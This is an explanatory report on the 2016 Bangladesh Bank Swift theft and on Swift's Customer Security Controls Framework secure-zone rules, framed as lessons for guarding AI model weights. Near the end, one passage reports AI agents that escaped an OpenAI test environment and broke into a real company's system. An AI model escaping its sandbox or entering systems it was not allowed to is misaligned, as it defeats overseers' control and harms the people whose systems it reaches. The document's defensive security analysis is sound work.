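# The Swift secure zone after the Bangladesh Bank theft, and what it suggests for protecting AI model weights

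## The Bangladesh Bank theft and Swift's response

Swift is a cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between financial institutions. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh, and used its Swift connection to order transfers of about $951 million from its dollar account in New York. They got away with $81 million. Swift responded with the Customer Security Programme (CSP), which requires users of the network to protect their Swift-related systems from the rest of their IT and to declare each year whether they have done so. Companies that build advanced AI have a similar problem protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In both cases, a large organisation has a few very valuable systems among many ordinary PCs, and an intruder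 who gets into one of the PCs will try to reach those systems from it.

### Messages, operators and logins

Swift carries messages but does not move money. Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To pay someone abroad, it sent the New York Fed a Swift message telling it to debit that account and pass the money on, usually through a correspondent bank (a bank that holds accounts for other banks and can link banks that don't deal directly with each other). The New York Fed could act on the message because it was authenticated as coming from Bangladesh Bank's systems, but the authentication did not prove that the person who sent it was authorized to do so.

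A bank creates, approves and sends these messages with software called a messaging interface. Bangladesh Bank used Alliance Access, a Swift product with more than 2,000 installations worldwide, according to a vendor figure reported by SecurityWeek. The bank runs the software on its own server. Alliance Access also keeps a copy of each message in a local database and prints confirmations, and the thieves targeted both functions. The people who use or administer the Swift-related systems are called operators. Typically one operator enters a payment and a second approves it, so that no employee can send money alone.

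Every operator has to log in, and an authentication service decides whether the login is valid. This service may be a list of users inside the messaging interface, or a separate server that checks one-time codes. In most large organisations it is a corporate directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, which holds everyone's user accounts, checks their passwords and records which groups they belong to. Each employee then has one account for email, shared files and business applications, which the IT department can close when the employee leaves. But anyone with a directory administrator's login, including an intruder who has taken it over, can reset any password or create any account, and every system that relies on the directory will accept the resulting logins.

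To pay himself in a bank's name, an attacker therefore needs to reach the bank's messaging interface and have it accept him as an operator. He doesn't need to compromise Swift's network or its cryptography.

### How the thieves got in

The fullest public account of the break-in is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI special agent's sworn affidavit supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It draws on forensic examination of the bank's machines and on about 100 search warrants for email and social media accounts.

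According to Shields's evidence, the preparations took well over a year. In October 2014 someone in the group began to look up banks in Bangladesh online. On 29 January 2015 one of the group's email accounts sent ten messages to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. Each was written as if from a job applicant and linked to a CV in a compressed file. A second batch went to ten recipients on 23 February. Between 29 January and 24 February, at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. Shields wrote that the links "may have hosted" the malware that gave the thieves their first foothold.

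By March 2015 the attackers had a backdoor on the bank's network, a program that let them return at will, transfer files and run other programs. It disguised its traffic as TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing. Many intrusion-detection systems ignore TLS traffic because they are designed on the assumption that they can't decrypt it. In May 2015 accounts were opened in the names of fictitious people at a bank in the Philippines to receive the stolen money, which arrived nine months later.

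What the thieves did inside the network for most of 2015 is less clear. They had ample time to study how the bank worked, and someone using an account tied to the group visited an online user guide to Swift. The malware is firmer evidence of surveillance. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) analysed tools that a user in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public malware repository. One routine searched the Alliance Access journal for a login under Bangladesh Bank's Swift code. If it found none, it waited five seconds and looked again. Each hour it sent a remote server a short code for "logged in", "logged out" or "no change", so that the thieves would know when the bank's connection to Swift was open.

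On January 20, 2016, the intruders scheduled a second backdoor to be installed. It ran only in a computer's memory and so left little on the disk. About thirty seconds later, a firewall change opened a port for incoming commands. On January 29 they moved from machine to machine across the network and reached the server that the bank called SWIFTLIVE, which hosted Alliance Access. They tried to log in to it at least four times, once using the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account at Bangladesh Bank. The same group had also been attacking that company, and Shields thought the attempt was a mistake by people running several break-ins at once.

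At some point the thieves obtained working logins. Security Affairs, a trade publication, reported that they took control of the Swift credentials, and Shields described the group impersonating bank employees who had the authority to create and send messages. Neither explained where the passwords came from. The thieves may have recorded keystrokes, found the passwords in a file or taken them from a directory, but the published evidence does not show which.

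### The orders and the vanishing records

On 4 and 5 February 2016, the thieves sent fraudulent messages instructing the New York Fed to transfer money from Bangladesh Bank's account, through named US correspondent banks, to accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The account numbers were real, but the Philippine accounts were held under false names. The messages were technically valid Swift messages, authenticated and sent from Bangladesh Bank's own system. 5 February was a Friday, the first day of the weekend in Bangladesh, and when the working week began in Dhaka on Sunday, the New York Fed was closed for the US weekend.

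The thieves also had to stop the bank from noticing, and most of the malware BAE Systems analysed served that purpose. Alliance Access keeps its messages in an Oracle database. One component of Alliance Access ran a check before continuing, and if the check failed, a conditional jump sent the program to an error routine. The malware overwrote that two-byte jump with two instructions that do nothing. The program then continued as though the check had succeeded, and the malware could change the database.

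The malware then searched the bank's messages for markers of the fraudulent transfers and deleted the matching records. It could also alter the balance where a statement from the New York Fed would have revealed the missing money. To make these changes, it logged in to the Oracle database as the most privileged user, with a command that needs no database password because Oracle trusts the operating-system account that runs it. Anyone with administrator control of the server could therefore also change the payment records.

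The attackers also had to hide the paper record, because Bangladesh Bank printed its Swift messages and an official could have noticed a strange confirmation in the printer tray. The malware intercepted the confirmations and sent altered copies to the printer instead. BAE Systems found the printer model, an HP LaserJet 400, in the print files.

The tool was meant to run until 6 a.m. on 6 February, when a companion program would erase it. But staff shut the server down on the 5th, and when they restarted it the next day, the malware failed to send the instruction to delete itself. Shields concluded that the thieves had left it behind by accident. Without that failure, investigators would know much less about how the thieves covered their tracks.

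### The sums, and what has come back

Published accounts give the size of the theft as $951 million, $101 million or $81 million because they measure different things. The thieves tried to take $951 million according to BAE Systems, or close to $1 billion according to Shields. Orders worth $101 million went through. Of that, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the recipient bank stopped it, and $81 million went to the Philippines, where launderers moved it through bank accounts, a money-remitting business and casino junkets.

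| Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|
| About $951 million | Ordered from the account in New York |
| About $850 million | Never left the account (by subtraction) |
| $20 million | Sent to Sri Lanka, stopped there and recovered |
| $81 million | Reached accounts in the Philippines |
| $14–15 million | Returned from the Philippines |
| About $66 million | Still missing in November 2026 |

The last two rows come from Bangladeshi press reports. According to a Bangla-language bdnews24.com report of 25 November 2026, the Philippine government recovered $15 million from the owner of one casino and handed it over, but $66.4 million has never been recovered. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, published in January 2026, gave slightly lower police figures of about $14 million, plus $68,000 through Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that held the fictitious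 accounts. The same newspaper reported that a court in Dhaka had ordered the confiscation of $81 million at RCBC. Ten months later bdnews24.com still counted the $66.4 million as lost, so the order does not seem to have recovered the money.

Bangladesh Bank has pursued RCBC in US courts since 2019. Reuters' *Philippine bank at center of cyber heist appeals New York court loss* reported that it accuses RCBC and several executives of conspiring in the theft, which RCBC denies. A federal court dismissed the first suit in March 2020. It found that Bangladesh Bank had not stated a claim under the racketeering statute and, according to *US court dismisses Bangladesh suit vs RCBC*, declined to hear the state-law claims. Bangladesh Bank then sued in the New York state courts, where Judge Andrea Masley refused to dismiss the case in January 2023. JD Supra described her ruling as part of a trend in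 New York of asserting jurisdiction over foreign banks that have little there beyond a correspondent account. In February 2024 an appeal court dismissed three claims of conversion (roughly, the civil counterpart of theft) but let the rest go forward, according to *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). In June 2024 RCBC lost a further attempt to have the case heard elsewhere.

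The suit was still ongoing in 2026, ten years after the theft, and the parties were disputing who could read the evidence. In January, the New York Supreme Court (2026) issued an order on sealing documents, including a deposition from the previous November. Another order followed in April.

### Who did it

The US government attributes the theft to North Korea. The June 2018 complaint named Park as a member of a hacking group working for the North Korean state, which security companies call the Lazarus Group. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) added two defendants, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il.

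Early public evidence for this was weak. Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* pointed out that the first published link, from BAE Systems in May 2016, rested only on the malware's file-wiping code. A second company confirmed the resemblance, but it relied on the same code. Programmers copy and sell code, so one shared routine does little to show that the same group was responsible.

Shields also reported that the email accounts that targeted Bangladesh Bank overlapped with those used in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and that some of the connected accounts had logins from North Korean internet addresses. The malware's password also strongly suggests a link to a separate North Korean hacking case. The January 2016 backdoor needed a 24-character password to install, and in the other case a foreign investigative agency had obtained a file of the same name whose password ended in the same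 21 characters. As far as the FBI knew, neither password had been published at the time.

However, the affidavit only had to show probable cause, the indictment is an accusation, and no defence lawyer has tested either at trial. The technical case still looks strong, and the remaining doubt is more about who else took part.

Investigators in Bangladesh have long suspected that the thieves had help from inside the country, but they have yet to show it. Prothom Alo reported again in November 2026 that people close to the inquiry believe a domestic ring assisted the thieves. Bangladesh Bank filed a criminal case on 15 March 2016 without naming a suspect, and the police Criminal Investigation Department (CID) took charge of it. On 25 November 2026 the CID missed its hundredth court deadline for submitting its report, and the magistrate set a new deadline of 30 December.

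The thieves could have carried out the break-in that Shields described without an insider. They got onto the network through job-application emails and stayed long enough to learn the bank's routines. But his account does not rule out an insider, because he was building a case against Park and had no need to ask whether anyone at the bank had deliberately ignored the break-in.

### The dispute over blame

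In the spring of 2016, Bangladesh police investigators said that the bank had no firewall and had networked its Swift computers with second-hand switches that cost about $10 each. Switches join computers into a network. Unlike better models, the cheapest can't divide the network into separate segments or log its traffic, which makes it easier for an intruder to move around and harder to investigate the break-in later. The investigators also said that, after technicians connected a new settlement system for domestic payments, the Swift computers were on the same network as about 5,000 other PCs at the bank.

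The police partly blamed Swift. Fortune (2016) quoted Mohammad Shah Alam, who headed the CID's forensic training institute, as saying that Swift should have warned the bank. "It was their responsibility to point it out," he said, adding that his team had found no sign that Swift did so before the theft. Swift denied responsibility for the weaknesses the officials had listed and said that Bangladesh Bank, like any other user, was responsible for securing its own systems and the environment around them, including its passwords.

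The police had access to the premises, but their claims call for some caution. They worked for a state whose central bank had just lost a fortune and stood to recover some of it from others. Their claims reached the public through interviews, and the CID has failed a hundred times to file the formal report that might support them. The FBI's evidence does match their main claim, however. The intruders travelled from an infected office computer to the Swift server over the bank's internal network, so any barrier between the two failed to stop them.

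The police's claim that the bank had no firewall is less certain, because Shields reported that the intruders changed a firewall's settings on 20 January. He did not specify which kind of firewall. Most likely, he meant the software firewall built into an individual computer, and the police meant a device guarding the network or the Swift room.

The evidence supports Swift's narrow defence that its central network was not breached. Neither technical account points to such a breach, and the network delivered messages that the bank's own system had authenticated. The public record does not resolve whether Swift or its contractors left the local installation in a poor state, or whether Swift should have inspected its customers' premises.

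### Three separate failures

The thieves got past different kinds of defences, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

The first failure was in the network. A central bank employee who opens a stranger's CV should not expose the payment server, but at Bangladesh Bank there was a path from the employee's computer to that server. The intruders also kept a backdoor in place from March 2015 until January 2016. The network failure is the best documented of the failures, and the evidence for it does not depend on the police account of the switches.

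The thieves operated the Swift system as though they were staff, so the bank's logins did not keep them out. The theft shows that an intruder with a valid operator login and a route to the server can send real payment orders. It does not show that a shared directory caused the loss, because neither Shields's account of the theft nor BAE Systems' analysis mentions a corporate directory. The case for keeping Swift operators' accounts out of the corporate directory therefore has to rest on how directories work and on what intruders have done elsewhere.

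The checks on payments also failed, though not completely. Inside the bank, staff relied on the local database and printed confirmations to see what had gone out, and both came from the server that the thieves controlled. The malware could not have interfered with a comparison against records obtained another way, such as a statement collected directly from the New York Fed. Outside the bank, checks stopped orders for some $850 million but let through $101 million, of which the recipient bank in Sri Lanka then stopped $20 million. The defences that limited the loss were therefore at other institutions, where the thieves could not tamper with them.

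### From a software patch to a programme

Swift's first public measures were modest. On 25 April 2016, the day BAE Systems published its analysis, Swift released a software update to block the malware. Nextgov's *Bangladesh Bank Robbers Compromised Global Financial System to Hide Their Tracks* (2016) reported that Swift also warned its users to scrutinise their own security. The update addressed how the intruders hid the theft, but it could do little to prevent such a theft, because the intruders used the malware only after they had reached the server and could send messages from it. Intruders with that much control can also write new malware that the update would not necessarily block.

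Shields linked the same group to break-ins at banks in Vietnam, the Philippines, elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Africa. In its dispute with the police, Swift had maintained that each user is responsible for its own systems. That position was awkward for a network that relies on trust between its members. The New York Fed had acted on Bangladesh Bank's messages with no way to see how Bangladesh Bank protected its server. If every bank's safety depends partly on the precautions of the banks that send it orders, letting each bank choose its own precautions puts all of them at risk.

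Swift announced the CSP in May 2016. Users remained responsible for their local systems, but Swift would now specify what this required and ask them to report on it. In spring 2017 it published the first version of the Customer Security Controls Framework (CSCF), which lists the programme's mandatory and advisory controls. Among other things, the framework called on users to separate their Swift-related systems from the rest of their IT. Swift gave users until the end of 2017 to declare how far they complied.

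## What the rules require and what they leave to the bank

Under the CSCF, Swift requires a bank to protect its Swift systems from a compromise elsewhere in its IT. Swift suggests doing this with separate authentication, which keeps the bank's Swift accounts out of the corporate directory. People often describe this method as a requirement, but a bank may use another if it protects those systems equally well.

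### How to read a control

The CSCF groups its controls under seven principles, and the first digit of a control's number gives the principle. In Swift's training course for v2026, the first principle is to restrict internet access and protect critical systems from the general IT environment. Control 1.1, "Swift environment protection", addresses the route the thieves took through Bangladesh Bank's network.

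Each control has the same main parts. The wording changes slightly from year to year, so the table shows which version each entry is based on.

| Part | Purpose | Content in control 1.1 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control objective | Sets the security goal | Protect the local Swift infrastructure from the outside world and from compromised parts of the general IT environment | v2021 |
| In-scope components | Lists the systems concerned | The messaging interface, the software and hardware that connect it to Swift, the jump server, dedicated operator PCs | v2022 |
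| Risk drivers | Lists the dangers to address | A compromised enterprise authentication system, stolen or replayed credentials, attacks from the internet, unauthorised access | v2022, from the near-identical control 1.5A |
| Control statement | Gives the means in a sentence | A separated secure zone | v2025 |
| Implementation guidelines | Describe common ways to build it | Firewalls, a jump server, passwords that stay inside the zone | v2022 |

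The v2022 entries come from Securitm, a Russian compliance service that reproduces the framework's text. The v2025 statement comes from the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches Swift's controls to a general catalogue of security measures. In v2025, the secure zone protects a user's Swift infrastructure "from compromises and attacks on the broader enterprise and external environments".

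A component can be in scope without being inside the secure zone. Control 1.5A, for example, lists general-purpose operator PCs as in scope, but its guidelines leave them outside the zone. The bank must still address the risk these PCs pose, usually by making their users connect through a jump server.

The first risk driver Swift lists is compromise of the enterprise authentication system, which at most banks is the corporate directory. Swift therefore asks the bank to plan for an intruder who already controls the service that checks logins for the rest of the bank. Another risk driver is credential replay, in which an intruder captures the proof of a login and reuses it without learning the password.

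### Two ways to comply

Swift lets a bank follow the guidelines or use an alternative, according to *Implement Controls*, its web page for users preparing to comply. Either way, the bank's solution has to meet the control objective, cover the in-scope components and mitigate the documented risks.

Swift also warns users not to treat the guidelines as a checklist. Under the v2022 text that Securitm reproduces, if a bank has skipped a guideline or followed only part of it, whoever judges compliance has to consider the bank's other safeguards and the particulars of its systems. The v2020 framework already contained the warning, according to InfoGuard's *SWIFT CSP v2020*.

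Judging a bank by whether it meets the objective can count against it as well as for it. Suppose a bank has followed every guideline on firewalls and passwords, but a backup server in the general IT environment can overwrite files on the Swift server. An intruder who takes over the backup server can change the Swift software, so the bank has not met the objective.

The secure zone is a means of meeting the objective, so in principle the same latitude applies to it, but a bank would struggle in practice to protect a server from compromised office PCs without separating it from them. The bank has much more choice over details such as where the zone's edge runs and which system checks the logins.

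The framework applies to any product. For banks that run Swift's own software, Swift's *Understand Controls* also refers to separate Security Guidance documents, which give minimum recommendations for configuring each of Swift's messaging interfaces.

A bank can't choose to leave out a mandatory control. But according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, a bank that declares itself non-compliant stays connected to the network, though its counterparties can see its status and Swift informs its supervisor.

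### What Swift asks about separate logins

The guideline behind the common summary is one of the design goals for control 1.1. In v2022, Swift asks banks not to store or use the secure zone's passwords and other authenticators in any system outside it. Securitm's copy also covers hashed and encrypted passwords, with an exception for encrypted backup files. Swift says the guideline is especially important for privileged accounts, which have administrator powers. A corporate directory that holds operators' passwords for the Swift systems plainly departs from this guideline, even if it stores them only as hashes.

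But Swift qualifies the request with the words "to the fullest extent possible", and then describes what a bank should do if its authentication service does sit outside the Swift secure zone. There are two acceptable arrangements:

- The authentication service is in another existing secure zone with similar controls. A bank might already have a protected zone for its production systems, with a directory that serves only that zone.
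- The outside service only filters connections at the boundary, and a second mechanism inside the zone decides who may log in. The second mechanism can be a separate identity system or the messaging interface's own list of users.

The second arrangement lets a bank keep using its corporate directory without relying on it for the final decision on access. Suppose an intruder takes over the directory and resets an operator's password. He can then get through the filter and reach the messaging interface, but the interface requires a different password, which it checks itself and which the reset did not change. He still has to steal that password some other way, perhaps by recording what the operator types.

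A bank that lets its corporate directory control operator logins, and adds nothing inside the zone, follows neither the guideline nor either arrangement. It can still claim to have an equivalent alternative, but the risk drivers make that hard to show, because the bank would need to explain why someone with full control of the directory could not make himself an operator. If he could, the bank has not addressed the first risk on the list, whatever other protections it has.

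Swift has probably kept this approach since v2022. The v2025 control statement still calls for a separated secure zone and doesn't mention directories. The Secure Controls Framework gave control 1.1 an overlap score of 5 with its own measure on separate directory and other IT services, and 8 with its measure on network segmentation. These scores are one organisation's reading of a one-sentence statement, but they fit the view that a separate directory is only one part of meeting the control.

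Published accounts of the later versions are consistent with this. Protiviti (2025), a consultancy, found no new mandatory controls or components in v2025, though Dionach's *Changes in the SWIFT CSCF 2025* mentioned minor clarifications to specific controls. usd AG's *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* (2025) described v2026 as an incremental step from v2025, and v2026's main changes concern other parts of the framework. A bank that plans to rely on either arrangement should check the v2026 wording before it builds anything.

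### What the flexibility gains and costs

Swift's rules have to suit a wide range of institutions, more than 11,000 in all according to Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024*. Under v2022, a large bank that already runs a well-guarded payments zone with its own directory can comply by using that directory. A second directory for Swift alone would give it more accounts to maintain for little extra safety. A small bank with a handful of operators can comply by using the user list built into its messaging interface, which may work better than a new directory that nobody on its staff knows how to run.

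Flexible rules that set a goal, such as surviving the loss of the corporate directory, also last longer than rules that prescribe a specific design. Login technology changes faster than a yearly rulebook, so a rule that required one kind of directory would soon exclude better options.

Phrases such as "similar controls" and "to the fullest extent possible" leave it uncertain what counts as compliance, and the bank is the first to decide. It has reasons to interpret them leniently, because separate logins cost money and annoy staff. For example, a bank might put its corporate directory behind a firewall and call the result another secure zone.

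The claim that a corporate directory sits in a zone with controls similar to those of the Swift secure zone should fail. The v2022 guidelines limit inbound connections to a Swift secure zone as far as possible, and the few usual exceptions are back-office applications, Swift's network and approved operators connecting to the jump server. A corporate directory has to accept traffic from every PC in the bank, so it is hard to see how its zone could have similar controls. The guidelines do not spell out this objection, so someone has to raise it.

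Flexibility also makes compliance harder to compare. Two banks can both declare that they comply with control 1.1 even if one has a separate directory and the other has persuaded its assessor that a shared one is safe enough. A counterparty that sees only the declarations can't tell which bank has the separate directory.

A stricter rule would be easier to check but not necessarily safer. If Swift required only a separate directory, a bank could install one and let the same administrators manage it from the same office PCs with the same passwords. The bank would pass, but an intruder with those passwords could control both directories. Swift therefore seems right to require users to meet the objective, though this makes the quality of the assessment much more important.

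### Which users need a secure zone

A user's architecture type determines which controls apply to it, and the type depends on the software the user runs. Swift defines five types and publishes a decision tree for choosing one. The first two types differ in who runs the communication interface, the software that links a messaging interface to Swift's network.

| Type | What the user runs in its own environment | Main secure-zone control |
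|---|---|---|
| A1 | The communication interface, and usually the messaging interface too | 1.1 |
| A2 | The messaging interface, with a service provider running the communication interface | 1.1 |
| A3 | Only a Swift connector, which is Swift software that passes messages to interfaces run by someone else | 1.1 |
| A4 | No Swift software, but a customer connector | 1.5 |
| B | Neither; staff enter payments by hand on a provider's screens | None |

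A bank can find its type by working down the table and stopping at the first row that fits. Bangladesh Bank ran Alliance Access on its own server, so it would now be type A1 or A2, depending on who ran its communication interface. Control 1.1 would apply in either case.

Outsourcing reduces what a user has to protect but does not remove the user's responsibility. Swift audits connectivity providers separately, and their customers must secure whatever remains on their own side. BDO adds that customers must obtain assurance that their providers comply.

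Control 1.1 covers types A1 to A3 because each has its own Swift software, and an intruder who reaches that software may be able to send messages in the bank's name. A type A4 user has no such software, so there is no local Swift infrastructure for control 1.1 to protect. But it does have a customer connector, such as a file-transfer server, that delivers payment instructions to a provider, which turns them into Swift messages. An intruder on the connector could insert a false instruction for the provider to convert.

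Swift closed this gap in v2022 with control 1.5A, where the "A" stands for advisory. Swift describes the control as "almost a copy of control 1.1", applied to the customer's connectivity infrastructure. It also includes the guideline on authentication, with the same two arrangements for a service outside the zone.

The copy is slightly looser than the original. It does not specify that the guideline covers hashed and encrypted passwords, and it allows a "restricted operational zone" instead of a secure zone. According to the v2022 text at Securitm, Swift meant the separation that users would normally already have between production systems and general IT. Users of types A1 to A3 also have to consider the control if they run a customer connector outside their existing Swift secure zone.

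Deloitte reported at the time that control 1.5A would become mandatory in v2023. It also found that v2022 had made the customer connector a mandatory component for type A4 under fourteen other controls, including those on security updates, multi-factor authentication and logging. That year, A4 users therefore had to patch and harden their connectors, but the secure zone around them was still only recommended.

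### What type B users escape

Type B users don't need to build a secure zone, and fewer controls apply to them overall. *CSP Update v2021 English*, a set of Swift slides from September 2020, shows that 14 of the 21 mandatory controls then in force applied to them, as did 8 of the 10 advisory ones.

Type B users are exempt from building a zone because the valuable systems belong to the provider. They still face the danger that the zone addresses, since the clerk who enters the payments works on a PC in the user's own network, and an intruder on that PC might be able to take over the session once the clerk has logged in. Other parts of the framework give the PC some protection. Control 1.4 in v2025, for instance, calls for controlled internet access on all operator PCs.

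Swift has also been narrowing type B. Until recently, a company could stay in type B even if its software sent payments to a provider automatically, as long as it used only client software and ran no connecting server. In v2025 Swift began to treat such clients as customer connectors. Dionach gives API consumers, middleware and file-transfer clients as examples. These clients were advisory components in v2025 and became mandatory in v2026.

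Under v2026, a firm whose accounting system sends payment files to its provider through a small file-transfer client is type A4. A firm whose clerk types the same payments into the provider's web page is still type B, but according to BDO, only organisations that enter all their payments by hand can attest as that type.

It is less clear whether a reclassified firm must put its client in a secure zone. usd AG lists fourteen mandatory controls that cover customer connectors in v2026, the same fourteen that Deloitte listed for v2022. Control 1.5 is not among them, even though the customer connector is an in-scope component in its v2022 text. The list may leave out control 1.5 because that control is already about connectors, or Swift may apply it more leniently to small clients. A firm that has just moved from B to A4 should check the scope of control 1.5 in v2026, because a secure zone is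 likely to be one of the more expensive things it must build.

### How the framework has grown

The first version of the CSCF had 27 controls and v2026 has 32. The number of mandatory ones has grown much faster.

| Version | Mandatory | Advisory | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 11 | First version |
| v2019 | 19 | 10 | Three promoted, two added |
| v2020 | 21 | 10 | Two promoted, two added |
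| v2021 | 22 | 9 | One promoted |
| v2022 | 23 | 9 | One promoted, 1.5A added |
| v2023 | 24 | 8 | 1.5 promoted |
| v2024 | 25 | 7 | 2.8 promoted |
| v2025 | 25 | 7 | None |
| v2026 | 26 | 6 | 2.4 promoted |

The v2022 and v2023 rows are inferred from the adjacent versions and the changes Deloitte and Protiviti reported. The v2026 count is Deloitte's. Over the whole period Swift added five controls and made ten mandatory, so the requirements grew mostly because advisory controls became mandatory.

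Swift introduces every new mandatory control as an advisory one first, to give users at least two yearly cycles to plan, budget and implement it, according to its *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system*. PwC (2017) described the advisory controls of the first version as optional good practices. Advisory controls now serve more as advance notice, and a bank that ignores one may not have enough time to comply when Swift makes it mandatory.

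Swift publishes a new version of the rules each July, and users attest against it between July and December of the following year. A bank therefore has up to about 18 months after publication to attest. Control 1.5 was advisory for only one version, v2022, before it became mandatory in v2023. Control 2.4, which covers data flows to the back office, had been advisory since 2017 and became mandatory only in v2026, at first just for new connections.

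Swift can issue an emergency version of the controls but rarely does. It names new threats, technology, regulation and user feedback as reasons to change them, though a new threat does not always lead to a new control. In its account of v2026, BDO discusses advanced AI systems that find and exploit software flaws faster, and mentions AI agents that escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into a real company's system. Swift has not added AI-specific controls in response. It expects users to apply the existing controls more urgently, because they will have less time to detect and contain an attack.

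A bank's obligations can grow even when the number of controls does not. When Swift decided that a file-transfer client was a customer connector, the total stayed at 32, but some users who had been type B took on new obligations. A bank therefore has to recheck its architecture type each year, even if its own systems have not changed. Version v2026 governs the attestations due by the end of 2026. On Swift's timetable, v2027 was due for publication in July 2026 and will govern attestations filed from July 2027.

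## Setting the boundary and the way in for operators

To build a secure zone, a bank lists every machine that can send a Swift message or control a machine that does, and decides which go inside. It then blocks all traffic across the zone's boundary except what the payments need. Operators and accounting systems are the hard cases, because operators usually want to work from the PC they use for email, and accounting systems have to send payments into the zone all day.

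### What goes inside

Swift's v2022 guidelines, in Securitm's copy, place the components as follows.

| Component | What it does | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging interface | Creates, approves and sends messages | Inside |
| Communication interface, SwiftNet Link | Connect the messaging interface to Swift's network | Inside |
| Swift connector | Passes messages to interfaces that someone else runs | Inside |
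| Browser-based GUI | Serves the operators' web pages | Inside |
| Hardware security module (HSM) | Holds the keys that authenticate the bank's messages | Inside |
| Jump server | Relays operators' sessions from outside | Inside |
| Dedicated operator PCs | Serve for Swift work and nothing else | Inside |
| General-purpose operator PCs | Serve for email, browsing and office work | Outside |
| Back-office systems and middleware | Generate payments and carry them to the zone | Either |
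| Test systems | Try out changes on dummy messages | Outside, if fully separate |
| Development systems | Build and modify software | Outside, with no link to Swift |

An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys without releasing them. Protecting the HSM alone would achieve little, because a thief who controls the communication interface can get the HSM to sign messages without copying its keys.

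An operator's PC belongs inside the secure zone if it has Swift's own client software installed. The bank can keep the PC outside by installing the software only on the jump server.

Test systems may stay outside only if they have their own HSM and handle nothing but test traffic. Akram's *SWIFT CSP 2026*, a guide from the security consultancy Foregenix, applies the same rule to pilots of new technology, so a test environment is out of scope only if nobody can configure it to process live payments. Swift therefore treats a spare server as live if staff could switch it to live traffic in an emergency. It also treats a bank's disaster standby site as live, since that site can send the same messages as the main one.

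Akram also counts an application as in scope if it runs on the same host as a Swift component or shares credentials with one. A bank that puts a reporting tool on its Swift server to save money therefore has to secure the tool as well. Swift asks banks to review the software in the zone and remove anything that does not support the zone's operation or security. It gives email access as an example of something to question.

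### A zone for Swift alone or for all payments

Swift lets the bank choose the size of the zone. The zone can hold only the Swift components, or the bank can extend an existing protected area, such as one for all its payment systems, to include them.

Machines inside the zone may communicate freely with each other, so each machine added gives an intruder another place from which to attack the messaging interface without crossing a firewall. Swift therefore requires the bank to protect any non-Swift system in the zone to the same standard as the Swift ones, which takes more work as the zone grows.

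On the other hand, a narrow zone has more traffic crossing its edge. If the payment engine is outside, the bank has to maintain a firewall rule and an authenticated link for it. A large bank that already runs a strict payments zone may be safer adding a few Swift servers to it than running a small separate zone that its staff rarely look at. For a bank with a handful of servers and no such zone, the narrow zone is easier to get right.

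A bank can also combine the two by dividing a large zone internally. *Environment protection*, IBM's deployment guide for its Swift software, allows customers to spread the components over several zones and shows a layout with the communication interface in a separate zone. An intruder who has taken over the messaging software must then get through another firewall to reach the link to Swift.

In the cloud, the equivalent of a separate zone is a separate account. AWS's *Requirement 1* recommends a dedicated account for the live Swift zone, with test and development in others. It is part of a guide to v2022 that AWS now marks as historical. The customer can set a policy that blocks anyone from starting unapproved types of service in the account. The customer can also run a tool that reports when the configuration no longer matches the approved design, a check that few banks with physical servers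 can do so easily.

### The firewall and its rules

Swift's guidelines call for stateful firewalls at the edge of the zone. A stateful firewall tracks open connections, so it can let through the reply to an approved request and block the same traffic when it wasn't requested. Simple lists of permitted addresses may add protection, but Swift does not consider them sufficient alone. The firewall should serve only the secure zone, though it can be a virtual one on shared equipment.

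Swift is less strict about switches. A bank may use the same switches for the secure zone and the rest of its network if it divides the traffic into virtual networks. According to the Bangladeshi police, Bangladesh Bank's $10 switches could not do this.

A firewall administrator can open a way through the firewall, so the bank has to protect the administrator's login as carefully as it protects the zone. Swift asks that this login not depend on the bank's general authentication service, and that administrators reach network devices over a separate or tightly controlled management network. Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a 2026 guide from a company that connects other firms to Swift, says that v2026 requires multi-factor authentication for administrators' external access to firewalls.

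The rules block all traffic by default. The bank then approves each flow by name, and Swift doesn't permit "allow any" rules. The exceptions usually include outgoing logs and backups, as well as connections to the back office, Swift and the jump server.

In AWS's sample deployment, the database accepts connections only from the messaging software, on port 1521, and the messaging software accepts administrators only from a named desktop, on port 8443. But the sample also opens every port to Swift's address range, which is looser than necessary. AWS warns that its firewalls allow all outbound traffic until the customer restricts it.

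Outbound firewall rules are easy to neglect because most people think of a firewall as keeping intruders out. Blocking unapproved outbound connections would have stopped the malware's hourly reports from Bangladesh Bank, unless the thieves had found an approved machine to relay them.

Control 1.4 deals with the internet, the largest outbound route, for both the systems inside the zone and the PCs that connect to it. AWS's simplest solution is to give the zone no internet gateway and set a policy that stops anyone from adding one. An intruder may still be able to smuggle data out inside requests to the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, so AWS suggests filtering those requests.

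Swift asks the bank to log connections through the firewall and to review the firewall's rules at least once a year. A year is a long time to leave a mistake in place, and temporary rules are an obvious source of mistakes. One reason banks need temporary rules is to let security testers into the secure zone. Simonnet (2020), who tested clients' Swift systems professionally, found in *Testing SWIFT systems in a more secure world* that few banks had a clear procedure for this, and that some misread Swift's rules as forbidding it.

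Two arrangements worked for Simonnet's clients. Some added a firewall rule for only the tester's laptop and deleted it after the test. Others kept a test machine, either in the zone or with temporary access to it, and switched it on only when needed. Simonnet preferred to test a replica of the zone, which avoids any risk to live payments. However, a replica may not include a forgotten rule from the live firewall, so the bank also has to check the live rules.

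### The layer underneath

Many banks run their Swift systems as virtual machines, several of which share a physical computer controlled by software called a hypervisor. A hypervisor administrator can copy a virtual machine's disk or change its settings without sending anything through the firewall. If the administrator manages the hypervisor from an ordinary office PC, an intruder on that PC can do the same.

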